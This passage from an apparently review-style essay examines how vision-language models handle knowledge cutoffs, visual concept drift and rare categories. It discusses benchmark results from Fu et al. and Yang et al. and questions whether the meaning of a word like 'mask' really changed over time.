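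Even when Jiang and colleagues gave the models a text that contained the answer, LLaVA scored only 56.1 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 75.0. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain many of the errors. Some may come from the scoring, which counts a reply as correct only if it contains the exact wording of the answer key.

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*, tested 17 newer models on images from news sites, YouTube and scientific papers published between April 2024 and May 2025. Without a search tool, the best model, GPT-4.1, identified what was shown in 16.5 per cent of cases. The low scores are partly due to how the questions were selected, because Fu and colleagues had removed every question that at least half of a small group of leading models could answer.

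A comparison between models also suggests that time is not the main difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.3 per cent, slightly less than GPT-4.1, although its training data ran to January 2025, seven months later than GPT-4.1's, and covered most of the period the images came from. A clearer test would compare each model's scores on equally hard questions about events before and after its own cutoff.

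A model's training cutoff is hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which examines text models, found that training data often ends well before a model's release and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different stages of training. Questions about events shortly before the official cutoff may therefore be new to the model, as may questions about later events.

In the test by Fu and colleagues, searching by image raised GPT-4.1's score on news pictures from 27.0 to 42.0 per cent. Searching by text lowered it to 25.0 per cent, presumably because it is hard to write a query for something one cannot name. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The benefit of looking things up probably applies better to them, since every model's training data still has a cutoff date.

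### "Concept drift" without a change of meaning

Yang, Lu and Yu (2024), in *Adapting Multi-modal Large Language Model to Concept Drift From Pre-training Onwards*, study a different problem that they also call concept drift. They use the broad definition, which covers any change in the joint distribution, and divide it into two kinds. "Tailed drift" comes from categories with very few training examples, and they describe it as a change in P(X) while P(y|X) stays the same. "OOD drift" comes from inputs of unknown categories and changes both P(X) and P(y|X).

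Neither involves a word acquiring a new meaning. The main training set, ImageNet-LT, is a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 pictures per category, and the experiments do not use the pictures' dates. Training on such a set and testing on equal numbers of pictures per category is label shift. Label shift can also change P(y|X), as in the pneumonia example, so tailed drift does not strictly fit its own definition.

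The experiments are still informative about rare categories. Yang and colleagues measured the angle between each category's average image vector and its average text vector. The angle was 33 degrees after training on ordinary ImageNet and 49 degrees after training on ImageNet-LT, so images and names matched less well with ImageNet-LT. But ImageNet-LT is also only about a tenth of the size, so the comparison does not separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of less data.

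Their remedy replaces the usual similarity in contrastive training with one that falls off more sharply as two vectors move apart:

similarity = 2 / (κ(1 − cos θ) + 1)

Here θ is the angle between the vectors and κ sets how sharp the fall is. Pictures of common categories then have less influence on the vectors of rare ones. On ImageNet-LT, this brought the angle back to 36 degrees.

Fine-tuning on imbalanced data can also reduce a model's existing accuracy on rare categories. When CLIP was adapted to ImageNet-LT by ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on categories with fewer than 20 training pictures fell from 69.6 to 39.9 per cent, while accuracy on those with more than 100 rose from 82.0 to 83.0. The method of Yang and colleagues achieved 74.1 per cent on the rare categories and 79.5 on the common ones. Its overall accuracy of 77.2 per cent equalled that of the best earlier method, so its advantage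 was mainly a more even spread of errors across categories.

For unknown inputs, they trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR100 and tested on four sets of unrelated images. Their method let through fewer unknown images than the best earlier method on three of the sets. On the fourth, a set of textures, it let through 45.1 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for the earlier method. Later data may well contain both rare categories and unknown inputs, but these experiments do not test what happens when people start to use a label differently.

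### How much of this concerns meaning

Of the words in these experiments, "mask" comes closest to changing its meaning. In the classification test of Garg and colleagues, earlier pictures show masquerade masks and later ones show surgical and protective masks, which they describe as a shift in the category's definition. But people called surgical masks "masks" long before the pandemic, and an annotator in 2014 would probably have accepted the word for a photograph of a masked surgeon. The definition may have stayed the same while surgical and protective masks became far more common in pictures.

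The dated captions cannot show whether a word's usage has changed, because each year's labels come from that year's captions. If usage shifts, the labels shift with it, and nobody has labeled the old pictures by the new usage or the reverse. The selection step may even hide a change, since it compares every caption with one fixed definition and could discard captions that use the word in a new sense.

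VCT-107 and CLEAR100 keep their classes fixed, and the tests on recent news add new names rather than new senses of old ones. There is good evidence that changing images and unfamiliar names lower scores, but these studies offer little evidence about changes in what an existing word covers, beyond the example of "mask". The best evidence that a mismatch in meaning causes errors still comes from differences between datasets, such as the two senses of "mouse" that lead SAM 3 to make mistakes.

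The yearly models that Garg and colleagues trained would allow a more direct test. A researcher could give the 2016 and 2022 models the same photographs of carnival masks and surgical masks and compare how closely each model matches them to the word "mask". Any difference would come from what the models had learned. More surgical masks in the training data could have the same effect as a new meaning, so people would also have to judge the photographs by both 2016 and 2022 usage. This may make "mask" a poor word to start with. Pégeot and colleagues point to methods from language research that detect changes in word meaning in dated text, which could help find better candidates.
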